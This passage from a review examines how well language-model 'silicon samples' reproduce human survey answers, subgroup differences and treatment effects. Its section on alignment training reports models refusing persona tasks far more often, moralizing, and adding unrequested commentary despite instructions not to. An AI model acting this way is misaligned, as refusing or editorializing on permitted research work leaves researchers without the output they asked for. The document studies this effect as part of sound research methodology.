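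Ahnert and colleagues presented the same options in original and reversed order, each with and without letter labels. They measured agreement across the four versions with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. For their largest models, agreement was 0.27 when they read the first token's probabilities and 0.74 when the models had to write out a permitted answer. People also react to the order of options, so complete stability is not the ideal. Hou and Wang recommend shuffling the options in the simulation if the human survey shuffled them, and then comparing the two order effects.

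The way the researcher obtains the model's answers affects the match, even when the order is fixed. Ahnert and colleagues tested eight methods on ten models, generating 32 million simulated answers. Making the model choose one option generally gave the best predictions of individuals' answers, while asking it to state a probability for every option gave the best match to group distributions.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampled answers are, directly affects their spread. At temperature T, the software draws option k with probability

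qₖ(T) = qₖ^(1/T) / Σ qⱼ^(1/T), summed over all options j

Suppose that, for every persona, a model gives the answers 1 to 5 their correct probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10%. At a temperature of 1, its sampled answers have the human variance of 1.2. At 0.5, the shares become 4, 15, 62, 15 and 4%, and the variance falls to about 0.6. At 0, every simulated respondent answers 3. A researcher who samples at a low temperature can therefore find variance compression in a model whose probabilities are correct.

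Small changes in wording can affect the match as much as a change of model. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models to answer for 340 people from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. On a five-point question about whether vaccines are safe, giving each persona's income as a bracket instead of a dollar amount moved GPT-5.4-mini's answers 0.12 further from the human distribution in Wasserstein distance, but moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers 0.13 closer. When Huang and Lee reran an unchanged prompt one to two months later, the distance fell by 0.09 for GPT-5.4-mini and rose by 0.04 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

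### Individual agreement against distributional fit

In November 2026, Huang and Lee mainly asked whether prompts that better predict individuals' answers also better reproduce the distribution of answers. They used six prompts that varied in style and in where the persona's party appeared. The casual style described the persona in sentences, while the formal style used labelled fields, like a survey record. A second survey question measured, on a three-point scale, how much confidence people had in the federal government's oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety.

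To measure individual agreement, they used quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones:

κ = 1 − MSE / D, where D = Var(y) + Var(ŷ) + (mean of y − mean of ŷ)²

MSE is the mean squared error of the simulated answers, and D is the error expected if the simulated answers were unrelated to the real ones. Changing the prompt raised kappa in 23 of 24 comparisons, but only seven of the gains remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The simulated distribution usually moved closer to the human one as well.

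The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.6 on federal oversight. Averaged over the positions of party, the formal style raised its kappa by 0.046 but moved its answers 0.036 further from the human distribution. The formal style moved the other two models' answers closer to that distribution. The result also appeared with two other formal wordings, so it probably didn't depend on the wording of one sentence.

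Claude's mean squared error rose slightly, by 0.017, so its answers did not get closer to the real ones on average. Kappa rose because changes in the spread and mean of the simulated answers made D, in kappa's formula, grow even more. Eight of the 23 gains were of this kind, and a researcher who reported only kappa would have counted them as better predictions.

This result comes from one model on one question, so it does not show that the two goals usually conflict. But a researcher who chooses a prompt by its individual-level score cannot assume that the simulated distribution will also match the human one.

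### Beyond one question at a time

To examine the relations between answers, Hou and Wang split the covariance of two answers, Y₁ and Y₂, into a part within personas and a part between them, where X is the persona:

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[Cov(Y₁, Y₂ | X)] + Cov(E[Y₁ | X], E[Y₂ | X])

If the model answers each question in a separate conversation, the first part is zero. Two people with the same age, sex and party may differ in how much they trust institutions in general, which would affect their views of both courts and banks. A trait like this cannot carry over between separate conversations unless the persona prompt states it.

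*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) shows that the ranking of two methods can depend on whether the test includes correlations between questions. It compares OpinionGPT, a model fine-tuned on text from particular demographic groups, with persona prompts given to a small general model. OpinionGPT came closer to the marginal distributions in the World Values Survey but did worse on the correlations, which neither method reproduced faithfully.

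In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose scoring every simulation on three kinds of fidelity. Marginal fidelity is how closely the distribution of simulated answers matches the distribution of human answers. Individual fidelity is how closely each simulated respondent matches their real counterpart. Structural fidelity is how closely the simulation reproduces the relations between people's characteristics and their answers. They tested the scheme on a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. Each person's discernment score is their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones.

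For the structural axis, the authors calculated how strongly each of twelve characteristics, such as education and faith in intuition, correlates with discernment, once among the humans and once in the simulation. They then compared the two lists of correlations, x and y, with Lin's concordance coefficient:

ρ = 2 Cov(x, y) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)²)

This coefficient reaches 1 only if the two lists are identical, whereas an ordinary correlation would also reach 1 if the simulation doubled every relation. The marginal axis uses Wasserstein distance, and the individual axis uses a correlation and the mean absolute error.

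| Method | Structural: concordance (higher is better) | Marginal: Wasserstein (lower is better) | Individual: correlation (higher is better) | Individual: MAE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims in one prompt | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| One claim per prompt | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| All claims in one prompt, with five real respondents as examples | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
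| Model trained on 74 real respondents, with an added classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Adding examples to the prompt cut the marginal distance by two thirds but slightly lowered the structural score. A researcher who measured only marginal fidelity would have chosen the prompt with examples over the one-claim prompt, which was much better at reproducing which people can tell true claims from false ones. The one-claim prompt's better result does not contradict Hou and Wang's argument, because the prompt already included all twelve characteristics.

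OpinionQA covers only the United States and scores each question separately, but no single dataset has replaced it. *SocioBench* (2025) extends the approach across countries, with 481,629 respondent records from the International Social Survey Programme on ten topics. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard set of tests, because earlier studies each used their own tasks and measures, which made their results impossible to compare.

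The largest departure from OpinionQA is SSDataBench, which Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) present in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data*. They argue that simulated data should meet the standard of a representative survey, whose statistics approximate those of the population. This property is statistical realism, and it does not require the simulation to get any particular person right. The benchmark compares 15 models with seven social surveys, four of which follow the same people over time, on five kinds of pattern:

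- the distribution of a single variable
- the association between two variables
- the prediction of an outcome from several variables
- the distribution of life-event sequences, such as the order in which people marry and have children
- the association between those sequences and people's other characteristics

The last two kinds need each simulated person to have a consistent history, which separate survey questions cannot test. None of the five compares people who received a treatment with people who did not.

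## How closely do models reproduce the answers of human subgroups?

On 30 September 2026, the Pew Research Center, whose polls supplied the questions for OpinionQA, published its own test of whether simulated respondents can duplicate a high-quality opinion poll. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) concludes that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

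Pew is a non-profit organization, but it takes a side in this debate. Two days earlier, in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026), it restated its commitment to surveying real people and said that it does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Still, its finding is hard to dismiss as the result of personas with too little detail, because Pew tested digital twins.

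### How the groups can be wrong when the average is right

Suppose that half of a survey's respondents are Republicans and half are Democrats, and that 60% of the Republicans and 40% of the Democrats answer yes to a question. Two faulty simulations could both get the overall share exactly right:

| | Republicans saying yes | Democrats saying yes | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 50% |
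| Model that always returns the most likely answer | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Model that hedges towards 50% | 55% | 45% | 50% |

The first model assigns the right probabilities but exaggerates a modest difference between the parties into a complete one. The second model halves the original difference.

The first model also shows how variance compression can go together with exaggerated group differences. The variance of a set of answers Y splits into the average spread within groups and the spread between the groups' averages, where X is the group:

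Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

If we code yes as 1 and no as 0, the real answers have a variance of 0.24 within the parties and 0.01 between them. The first model's answers have no variance within the parties and 0.25 between them. The total is 0.25 in both cases, so the overall variance ratio would be 1 even though the model's answers show no disagreement among Republicans or among Democrats.

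On a longer response scale, the total variance can shrink too. For example, if equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans rate a politician from 0 to 100, with party averages of 40 and 60 and a standard deviation of 25 within each party, the total variance is 625 + 100 = 725. A simulation might give party averages of 30 and 70 and a standard deviation of 10 within each party. The overall average is still 50 and the gap between the parties is twice as large, but the total variance falls to 100 + 400 = 500.

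A model that always returns the most likely answer can also erase a difference between groups. If 75% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats favour something, its answers will show unanimous support in both parties. This fault could therefore produce both patterns that Pew describes, although stereotypes in the training text would have much the same effect on the gaps between groups.

### Which groups come out worst

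*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) compared the answers of three leading models, given persona prompts, with ten American and Canadian surveys on seven topics, including health, crime, politics and technology use. The groups differed in sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Depending on the topic, the models either understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. On specific questions, they erased differences in reported access to services and other lived experience, and exaggerated differences by education, sex and race.

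Ratto also found that the models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. A model can do worse than the average and still reproduce the differences between groups. In the earlier zoning example, 40% of renters and 16% of homeowners want to limit local rules, and the average is 28%. Using the average for both groups gives an error of 12 points for each. A model that answered 55% and 31% would get the 24-point difference between the groups exactly right but miss each group's answer by 15 points. The models also rarely identified the groups that differed most, which is stronger evidence against them because an error that shifts every group's answer by the same amount cannot explain it.

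Accuracy was lower for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) also found that performance is substantially worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. These findings undercut one of the main hopes for simulated respondents, that they could stand in for people pollsters struggle to reach.

Some of the apparent disadvantage of small groups may be noise in the human data, as Rennard and Xypolopoulos found for groups such as Republican atheists. But noise is unlikely to explain the largest errors. According to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, simulated respondents in the company's first test came within four percentage points of the population's answers to frequently asked political questions, but errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest. In a group of 30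 people who are evenly split on a question, the human share has a standard error of about nine points, less than a third of that largest error.

Verasight sells human surveys, so it is not a neutral source. Its paper *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes tests of a system called THESEUS, which pulled every party group's answers towards an even split, whereas Pew found an exaggerated party divide. The error was 6.6 points for the whole population, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents.

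THESEUS did well on questions that pollsters ask often. It came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, and newer models and live news did not help either. The good results are probably due partly to the many published polls in the models' training text. If so, they are a poor guide to how well a simulation will do on a new question.

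### The 2026 midterm elections

Forecasting an election that has not happened yet avoids this problem, because the result cannot be in the training text. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes such a test on 14 competitive races. Morris and two colleagues drew 1,000 personas per state from a detailed statistical description of the electorate, adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. They used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to estimate each persona's probability of voting for each side, and froze the forecasts five weeks before election day.

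They compared the forecasts with the preliminary returns and with polling averages from the same day as the forecasts. Positive numbers in the second row mean too much support for the Republican:

| | Silicon sample | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the two-party margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error | +5.7 points | +3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

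The root-mean-square error combines a lean shared by all the races with errors that vary from race to race, and its square is the sum of the squares of these two parts. Removing the shared lean (5.7 points for the silicon sample and 3.8 for the polls) leaves an error of √(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the silicon sample and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 points for the polls. The real polls were slightly better on both parts, but with only 14 races, one more correct call means very little.

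The result is respectable for a method that interviewed nobody in those states, but the personas already incorporated the last election's results and a new human survey of party identification, so the silicon sample partly reused existing human data. Verasight itself calls elections "arguably a best-case scenario" for the method.

The silicon sample was less accurate for subgroups. Morris and colleagues compared it with the CNN Voter Poll, which surveyed actual voters. The demographic differences in the two correlated at 0.79, so the simulation mostly got their direction right, but it understated their size. Its errors were largest for young people, people who had not voted in 2024 and independents who lean towards neither party. GPT-3 had also failed on such independents, for a similar reason. When party and past votes don't determine how someone will vote, the persona prompt contains little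 else that predicts it.

Morris and colleagues recorded probabilities instead of single answers, which may help to explain why this simulation shrank the divides while Pew's exaggerated them.

In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), a university team, made a similar attempt for the House of Representatives. They gave their personas synthetic biographies, memories of important events and, for some, recent news, then led them through the stages by which people are thought to answer a survey question. These personas favoured the Democrats more than personas built from demographics alone. The shift was in line with contemporary polls, but the simulated Democratic lead was 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Verasight's Senate simulation, by contrast, was about two points more Republican than the polls. The direction of the error evidently depends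 on how researchers build the simulation, so there is no standard correction.

### Stable answers that are still wrong

Researchers might hope to spot a bad simulation by running it again and checking whether the answers change. Kennedy and colleagues found that changing only the order of the facts in the persona prompt could move estimates of overall public opinion by ten percentage points or more.

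A silicon sample can give the same results every time and still not resemble people. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues tested this with a market-research survey on plant-based alternatives to meat, which their research centre's blog describes in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They ran the survey in three weekly waves, with a fresh human sample each week and 21 silicon samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The data cover 123 variables and 11,648 real and simulated respondents.

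The researchers generated simulated respondents in three ways. The simplest was to request a whole batch in a single prompt. The iterative method built respondents one after another. A two-stage method first created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample. The consistency rate is the share of checks on which one wave reproduced another:

| Source of answers | Consistency across waves |
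|---|---|
| Simple batch | 0.59 |
| Iterative generation | 0.75 |
| Two-stage generation | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

By this standard, the two-stage samples were as reliable as real ones. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all simulated conditions, and the better methods improved it much less than they improved reliability. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable, but product perceptions and the relations between variables, which a company would most want from such a survey, were much less stable.

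Jahn and colleagues' results are a good argument against substituting consistency checks for validation, which is tempting because the checks need no human data. A company that sells simulated respondents could truthfully advertise near-human reliability even if its product got most of the answers wrong.

### Bisbee and colleagues' test of ChatGPT

The best-known early warning came from Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. They used the same long-running American election survey as Argyle and colleagues, but studied its feeling thermometers, which ask people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They built personas from 7,530 people who had taken the survey in 2016 or 2020, and had ChatGPT's 3.5 Turbo model simulate each person 30 times. Each simulated respondent rated 16 groups, for a total of about 3.6 million ratings. The main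 analysis covers 11 of the groups.

Every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the groups' order of popularity was roughly right. Falling within one standard deviation is a lenient test. The standard deviation measures how much individual people differ from one another, and here it was often around 20 points, so a simulated average could be off by nearly that much and still pass.

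The simulated ratings also varied far too little, especially for racial and religious groups. The averages within each party were too extreme. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans, above all Black Republicans, were similarly extreme. These errors were 10 to 20 points, but averaging over the parties hid them, as in the example of the politician's ratings. The simulated country looked more politically hostile than the real one.

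Bisbee and colleagues then used regression, as many political scientists would with such data, to estimate how each characteristic (such as age, education or party) relates to the ratings when the others are held constant. They ran 22 regressions, one for each group and year, on the human and simulated ratings. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly between the two sources, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. A researcher using the simulated ratings would therefore have gotten the direction of the relation wrong for roughly 15% of all coefficients.

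With thousands of respondents, even small discrepancies can be statistically significant, so the 48% overstates how often the simulation was badly wrong. The changes of sign are more serious, and they were concentrated among characteristics other than ideology and party. The simulation was most accurate for ideology, but it gave party too much influence on the ratings. When the researchers kept only the political facts in the persona prompt, the average error hardly changed. ChatGPT was relying heavily on politics, and including a person's age, race or income did little to improve its accuracy.

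### What too little variance does to a study's design

Argyle and colleagues recommended silicon samples for planning human studies. One common planning task is a power calculation, which estimates how many people a study needs to detect an effect. Bisbee and colleagues showed that variance compression can make this estimate far too low.

Their example concerns the gap between how warmly people rate their own party and the other party. In 2012 the average gap was 47.4 points. A researcher wants to know how many people it would take to show that the gap has grown since then. If δ is the growth and σ is the standard deviation of individual gaps, the required number is approximately

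n = ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / δ)²

where z₁ = 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level and z₂ = 2.33 for a 99% chance of detecting the growth. The human data from 2016 and 2020 give δ = 7.8 and σ = 31.4, while ChatGPT's ratings give δ = 12.5 and σ = 16.1:

Human data: n = (4.29 × 31.4 / 7.8)² ≈ 298

Simulated data: n = (4.29 × 16.1 / 12.5)² ≈ 31

Bisbee and colleagues report a required sample of 33 for the simulated data, because an exact calculation for small samples gives a slightly higher number. The simulation cuts the required sample almost tenfold. The smaller standard deviation reduces it by a factor of 3.8, and the larger growth by a factor of 2.6.

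A researcher who trusted the simulation and recruited 33 people would have roughly a 30% chance, not 99%, of detecting the real growth in hostility between the parties. A researcher who failed to detect it might wrongly conclude that hostility had not risen.

The percentage error is also much larger for the growth in the gap than for the gap. The simulated gap was 59.9 points and the human gap 55.2, a difference of about 8%, but when we subtract the 2012 level from both, the simulated growth is 60% too large. A simulation can therefore estimate the level of an attitude fairly accurately and still badly misestimate how much it changed.

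### Drift and alignment training

Bisbee and colleagues ran the same simplified version of their prompt in April, June and July 2023. June's ratings were slightly less extreme than April's, but the difference could be due to chance. In July, after OpenAI updated the model on 25 June, the coldest ratings were clearly warmer and the warmest were somewhat cooler. Anyone trying to replicate the April results in July would unknowingly have been studying a different simulated population.

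OpenAI did not publish what it had changed. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback, or new training text, may have stopped the model from expressing the coldest feelings. The first possibility raises the more general question of whether training a model to be helpful and harmless makes it worse at imitating people who lack those traits.

Lyman and colleagues found that alignment training can keep models from answering purely in an assigned persona. They asked models to answer as people who liked, disliked or were neutral towards a group. Models without alignment training refused about 2% of the time, and aligned models refused up to ten times as often. Given the same wording, aligned models moralized in about 40% of their answers, compared with 1% for models without alignment training. Even when the prompt told aligned models not to editorialize or respond as an AI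 assistant, almost a quarter of their answers contained an assistant's commentary.

When the aligned models did express an opinion, it also matched the persona less often. Nearly 80% of the unaligned models' answers agreed with the attitude in the prompt, almost 20 percentage points more than for the aligned models. Most of this difference came from personas who disliked a group. When the persona liked the group, the two kinds of model behaved much more alike. When the researchers asked about cargo shorts instead of social groups, the aligned models were slightly better at giving an opinion and staying consistent with the prompt.

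This exercise had no human answers to compare with, so it tests how well models follow a persona more than it tests fidelity. The word-list study did have human answers, and alignment training helped there in some ways. Refusals almost disappeared, and most aligned models stopped after listing four words, while most models without the training kept writing. For all but one of the models that could do the task, alignment also brought the difficulty of guessing the writer's party closer to the difficulty with human lists. But it overcorrected the models' tone about the parties, from too negative to too positive.

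Alignment may also contribute to variance compression. Lyman and colleagues cite research showing that an aligned model gives less varied answers to the same prompt, and that its next-token probabilities no longer match the frequencies in the training text. This mismatch is smaller in larger models. Survey researchers need the model to preserve those frequencies so that it gives a minority view as often as people hold it.

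Alignment lowers fidelity most clearly where human attitudes are hostile or extreme. In other cases, it can make an otherwise unusable silicon sample usable. Lyman and colleagues recommend testing both aligned and unaligned models on the intended task, but researchers can do this only when a developer releases both versions.

### Favourable results and richer personas

Simulations have been better at identifying which group holds a view more strongly than at measuring how large the difference is. Lyman and colleagues cite a study of attitudes to COVID-19 by Kozlowski and colleagues, in which simulated respondents reproduced the observed differences between Republicans and Democrats in 84% of cases. The correlation of 0.79 in the midterm test is consistent with this. Knowing the likely direction of a difference may be enough for a researcher choosing hypotheses for a human study.

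The most encouraging results for individuals come from personas that contain far more than demographics. Park and colleagues built digital twins of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of interviews with them, then tested the twins on the General Social Survey. Their relative accuracy was 85%, according to *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). This measure allows for the fact that people don't always repeat their own answers:

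relative accuracy = twin's agreement with the person / person's agreement with themselves on a retest

For example, if people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, a twin that matches 68% of their answers has a relative accuracy of 85%. This adjustment is sensible because we can't expect a twin to predict a person better than the person's own earlier answers do. Another project, Twin-2K-500, built twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins matched 72% of the answers the researchers had held back, for a relative accuracy of 88%.

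These figures need a baseline, because many survey answers are easy to guess. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* used the Twin-2K-500 data to provide one. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, gives the main results. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people, and compared the twins' answers with the real people's answers to 164 new questions. They then repeated the exercise with less information:

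| Information in the prompt | Accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Full record of the person | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came without any personal information. The full record added only 0.002 to what the 14 demographic facts achieved. It helped more in predicting who would score higher or lower than others, raising the correlation between twins and people from 0.145 to 0.197, which is still weak.

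The twins' answers also tended towards those of the typical member of their demographic group, and they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political or religious views. On questions with objective answers, the twins were correct more often than their human counterparts, similar to the hyper-accuracy that Amirova and colleagues found in simulated patients. They also answered more often that people can be trusted, and underestimated how much time their counterparts spend on TikTok and Netflix.

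None of this refutes Park and colleagues. An interview may reveal things that 500 survey questions miss. The General Social Survey also asks about broad attitudes that a long interview is likely to touch on, while the new questions included topics such as the spread of fake news and job applications. But a relative accuracy of 85% is hard to interpret without knowing how a persona based only on demographics scores on the same questions. The figure also measures accuracy for individuals, not how well the model reproduces the distribution of answers within a group.

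Training a model on survey answers may help more than giving it longer descriptions of people. Lyman and colleagues cite work by Kim and Lee in which such training greatly improved predictions of missing answers and of answers to past surveys. Verasight reports difficulties even after giving its models real human responses to learn from. The two results concern different tasks, and filling gaps in a survey that people have already taken is much easier than replacing a survey.

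## Why does a match in answers not establish a match in treatment effects?

Even if a developer fixed every fault described so far and built a silicon sample that matched real people's survey answers exactly in every subgroup, the sample could still be completely wrong about how a message would change those answers. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, call responses and effects "distinct estimation targets", and simple arithmetic shows how a sample can match the responses without matching the effects.

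Take a population made up of two equally large groups, A and B, and a message in favour of some policy. Without the message, 30% of A and 70% of B support the policy. The message raises support in A to 50% and has no effect in B. Support in the whole population therefore rises from 50% to 60%, so the ATE is +0.10. The conditional treatment effects are +0.20 in A and zero in B. The table compares these people with two faulty simulators, and each arrow runs from support without the message to support with it:

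| | Group A | Group B | Everyone | ATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.60 | +0.10 |
| Survey-file simulator | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0 |
| Wrong-group simulator | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.60 | +0.10 |

### A perfect survey match and no effect

The survey-file simulator could be just a copy of a survey's data file. It looks up the person described in the persona prompt and returns that person's real answer, whatever else the prompt contains. Its total variation and Wasserstein distances from the human answers are zero, as is its individual-level error, and it reproduces every correlation in the survey. But it returns the same answer with or without a message, so its estimate for the effect of this message, or any other, is zero.

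An ordinary survey contains only the untreated answers, Y(0). If 50% support the policy without the message, anywhere from 0% to 100% could support it with the message, so the ATE could be anywhere from −0.50 to +0.50. Matching the untreated answers perfectly does not narrow that range.

Choosing between models by how well they match survey answers can favour the one that predicts treatment effects less accurately. A model might overstate support by three points everywhere, predicting a rise from 33% to 53% in A and no change from 73% in B. Both of its conditional effects would be exactly right, but the survey-file simulator would be closer to the untreated answers on every measure of distance.

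### The right average effect in the wrong group

Comparing the overall shares in both conditions would expose the survey-file simulator but not the wrong-group simulator, whose overall shares are 50% without the message and 60% with it, the same as among real people. Its ATE is therefore correct, and it also matches both groups before they read the message. A researcher who checked the subgroups in an ordinary survey and the overall shares in an experiment would not detect its error.

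The conditional effects are nevertheless reversed. A campaign that can reach only 10,000 people would gain about 2,000 supporters by sending the message to group A and none by sending it to group B, but it would choose B if it relied on the simulation. The simulation also gets the effect on polarization wrong. The real message narrows the gap between the groups from 40 points to 20, while the simulated one widens it to 60.

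The simulated ATE is correct only because the two groups are the same size, so the errors in the conditional effects cancel out. In a region where 80% of people belong to A, the true ATE is 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16, while the simulated ATE is 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04.

### What a tolerance allows

No real simulation matches exactly, so researchers accept one that comes close enough. Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, works out what this implies for the effect. Let e₀ be the largest error that the researcher accepts in the mean without the treatment, and e₁ the largest error with it. The error in the simulated effect is the treated error minus the untreated error, so it can be as large as the two tolerances together:

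|simulated ATE − human ATE| ≤ e₀ + e₁

A tolerance of five percentage points would seem reasonable for many polls. Suppose a message raises support among real people from 50% to 53%. A simulation that puts support at 55% without the message and 48% with it is within that tolerance both times, but shows an effect of −7 points. A simulation with 45% and 58% is also within tolerance, and shows +13 points. Nakajima's own test, which used simulated players in a repeated game, accepted average cooperation rates between 0.36 and 0.63 in every condition, so it allowed any effect from −0.27 to +0.27.

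These are worst cases. Errors that are the same in both conditions cancel, as in the earlier zoning example. But if the two errors are unrelated, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere within the five-point tolerance, the simulation would get the direction of the three-point effect wrong about a quarter of the time. The accuracy of the effect depends on how correlated the two errors are, which a separate pass mark for each condition does not measure.

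The same problem affects the distances used to score whole distributions. The gap between two means can be as large as the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. On a five-point scale, an OpinionQA alignment score of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of 0.2 points. A simulation that scores 0.95 in both the treatment and control conditions could therefore misestimate the treatment effect by up to 0.4 points, enough to turn an effect of +0.2 into −0.2.

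Tighter tolerances would help, but checking them requires large human samples. The simulation is guaranteed to get the direction of a three-point effect right only if e₀ and e₁ add up to less than three points. A researcher would need about 4,300 people in each condition just to estimate the human shares to within 1.5 points with 95% confidence, which means running the human experiment that the simulation was supposed to replace.

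### How many people changed their minds

Now suppose that a simulation has exactly the right share in each group and each condition. In group A, support rises from 30% to 50%, just as it does among real people. As with the zoning message, these shares don't show how many people changed their minds. The table gives the two extremes that fit them:

| Share of group A | Nobody put off | As many as possible put off |
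|---|---|---|
| Would support the policy either way | 30% | 0% |
| Persuaded by the message | 20% | 50% |
| Put off by the message | 0% | 30% |
| Would not support it either way | 50% | 20% |

The limits come from the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, a classical result about how often two events can occur together when we know only how often each occurs. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares who support the policy without and with the message, and let s be the share who would support it either way. Then

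max(0, p₀ + p₁ − 1) ≤ s ≤ min(p₀, p₁)

For group A, s lies between 0 and 0.30, so the share persuaded, p₁ − s, is between 0.20 and 0.50, and the share put off, p₀ − s, is between 0 and 0.30. Every value of s in this range fits the data equally well. In group B, where support stays at 70%, the message may have affected nobody, or it may have persuaded 30% and put off another 30%.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) uses these bounds to study how many people a change to a website or a social programme might hurt. More detailed information about people can narrow the range. With only the overall shares of 50% and 60%, we know that the message put off at most 40% of the population. Using the shares for A and B separately lowers the maximum to 30%. Kallus shows that the range shrinks to a single number only if everyone with the same recorded characteristics would give the same answer in at least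 one of the two conditions. Richer profiles of real people could bring researchers closer to this, but the digital twins described earlier are still far from predicting individuals' answers that well.

Researchers can instead assume that the message puts nobody off. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, study the persuasion rate, which is the share of people persuaded among those who would not have supported the policy otherwise. Under this assumption, the rate is the ATE divided by the share of people who would not have supported the policy otherwise, or 0.20 / 0.70 = 29% in group A. Without it, the bounds in Jun and Lee's *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) allow any rate from 29% to 71%. Jun and Lee find the assumption plausible for persuasive messages but note that an overly forceful message can provoke resistance. The assumption is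 little use to a campaign that wants to know whether its message will backfire, because it rules out that possibility in advance.

Economists met the same difficulty when they evaluated job training. Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994), in *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, showed that even an ideal experiment generally determines only a programme's mean effect, not the median or distribution of effects, unless the programme affects everyone in the same way. In one such experiment, they got plausible distributions of effects on women's earnings and employment only by assuming a strong positive relation between how people do with the programme and how they do without it. The published version, *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments* (Heckman, Smith and Clements, 1997), concludes that classical bounds reveal little about how a programme's effects vary.

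Human experiments have this problem too, so it shouldn't be counted against silicon samples alone. As Nakajima points out, even the exact distribution of answers in each condition doesn't determine how the answers pair up across conditions. Running the same persona through both conditions supplies only one possible pairing, which no ordinary human experiment can confirm. The two answers describe a single simulated person only if the treatment text leaves the persona's unstated traits unchanged, and user drift can prevent that.

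### What an exact match would settle

None of this means that a match in distributions can never establish an effect. The ATE is the difference between two means, so a simulation with exactly the right mean in both conditions must have the right ATE. If the means are also right within each group, the conditional effects must be right too:

| What the simulation matches exactly | ATE | Conditional effects | Individual effects |
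|---|---|---|---|
| Shares without the treatment, overall or by group | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Overall shares in both conditions | Fixed | Not fixed | Bounded |
| Group shares in both conditions | Fixed | Fixed | Bounded, usually more tightly |

The argument therefore applies to checks that cover only untreated answers, combine the groups or accept loose matches. Many of the comparisons in the earlier sections have at least one of these weaknesses. The weaknesses are not a fault in studies meant only to describe opinion, but they matter when someone cites those studies to support a simulated experiment.

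In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) show that any standard estimate of a treatment effect from simulated data is valid if, in each condition, simulated and human answers have the same distribution among people with the same characteristics. For the average treatment effect, only the means need to match. The researchers consider even this unrealistic in most cases, but they also show that it isn't strictly necessary, because human data can sometimes correct a simulation that doesn't match.

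Only people who have received a treatment can show what the treated mean should be, and nobody has yet received a new message. A researcher can check untreated answers to the same question, but the survey-file simulator would pass that check. Checking how well the model predicted the effects of earlier messages gives much better evidence, provided that the new message works in a similar way. Persson and colleagues conclude that researchers generally cannot verify the effect of a new intervention without human outcomes. A simulated experiment is "correct only by assumption", and the assumptions are hardest to defend where a simulation would save the most.

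### Do relations among attitudes fill the gap?

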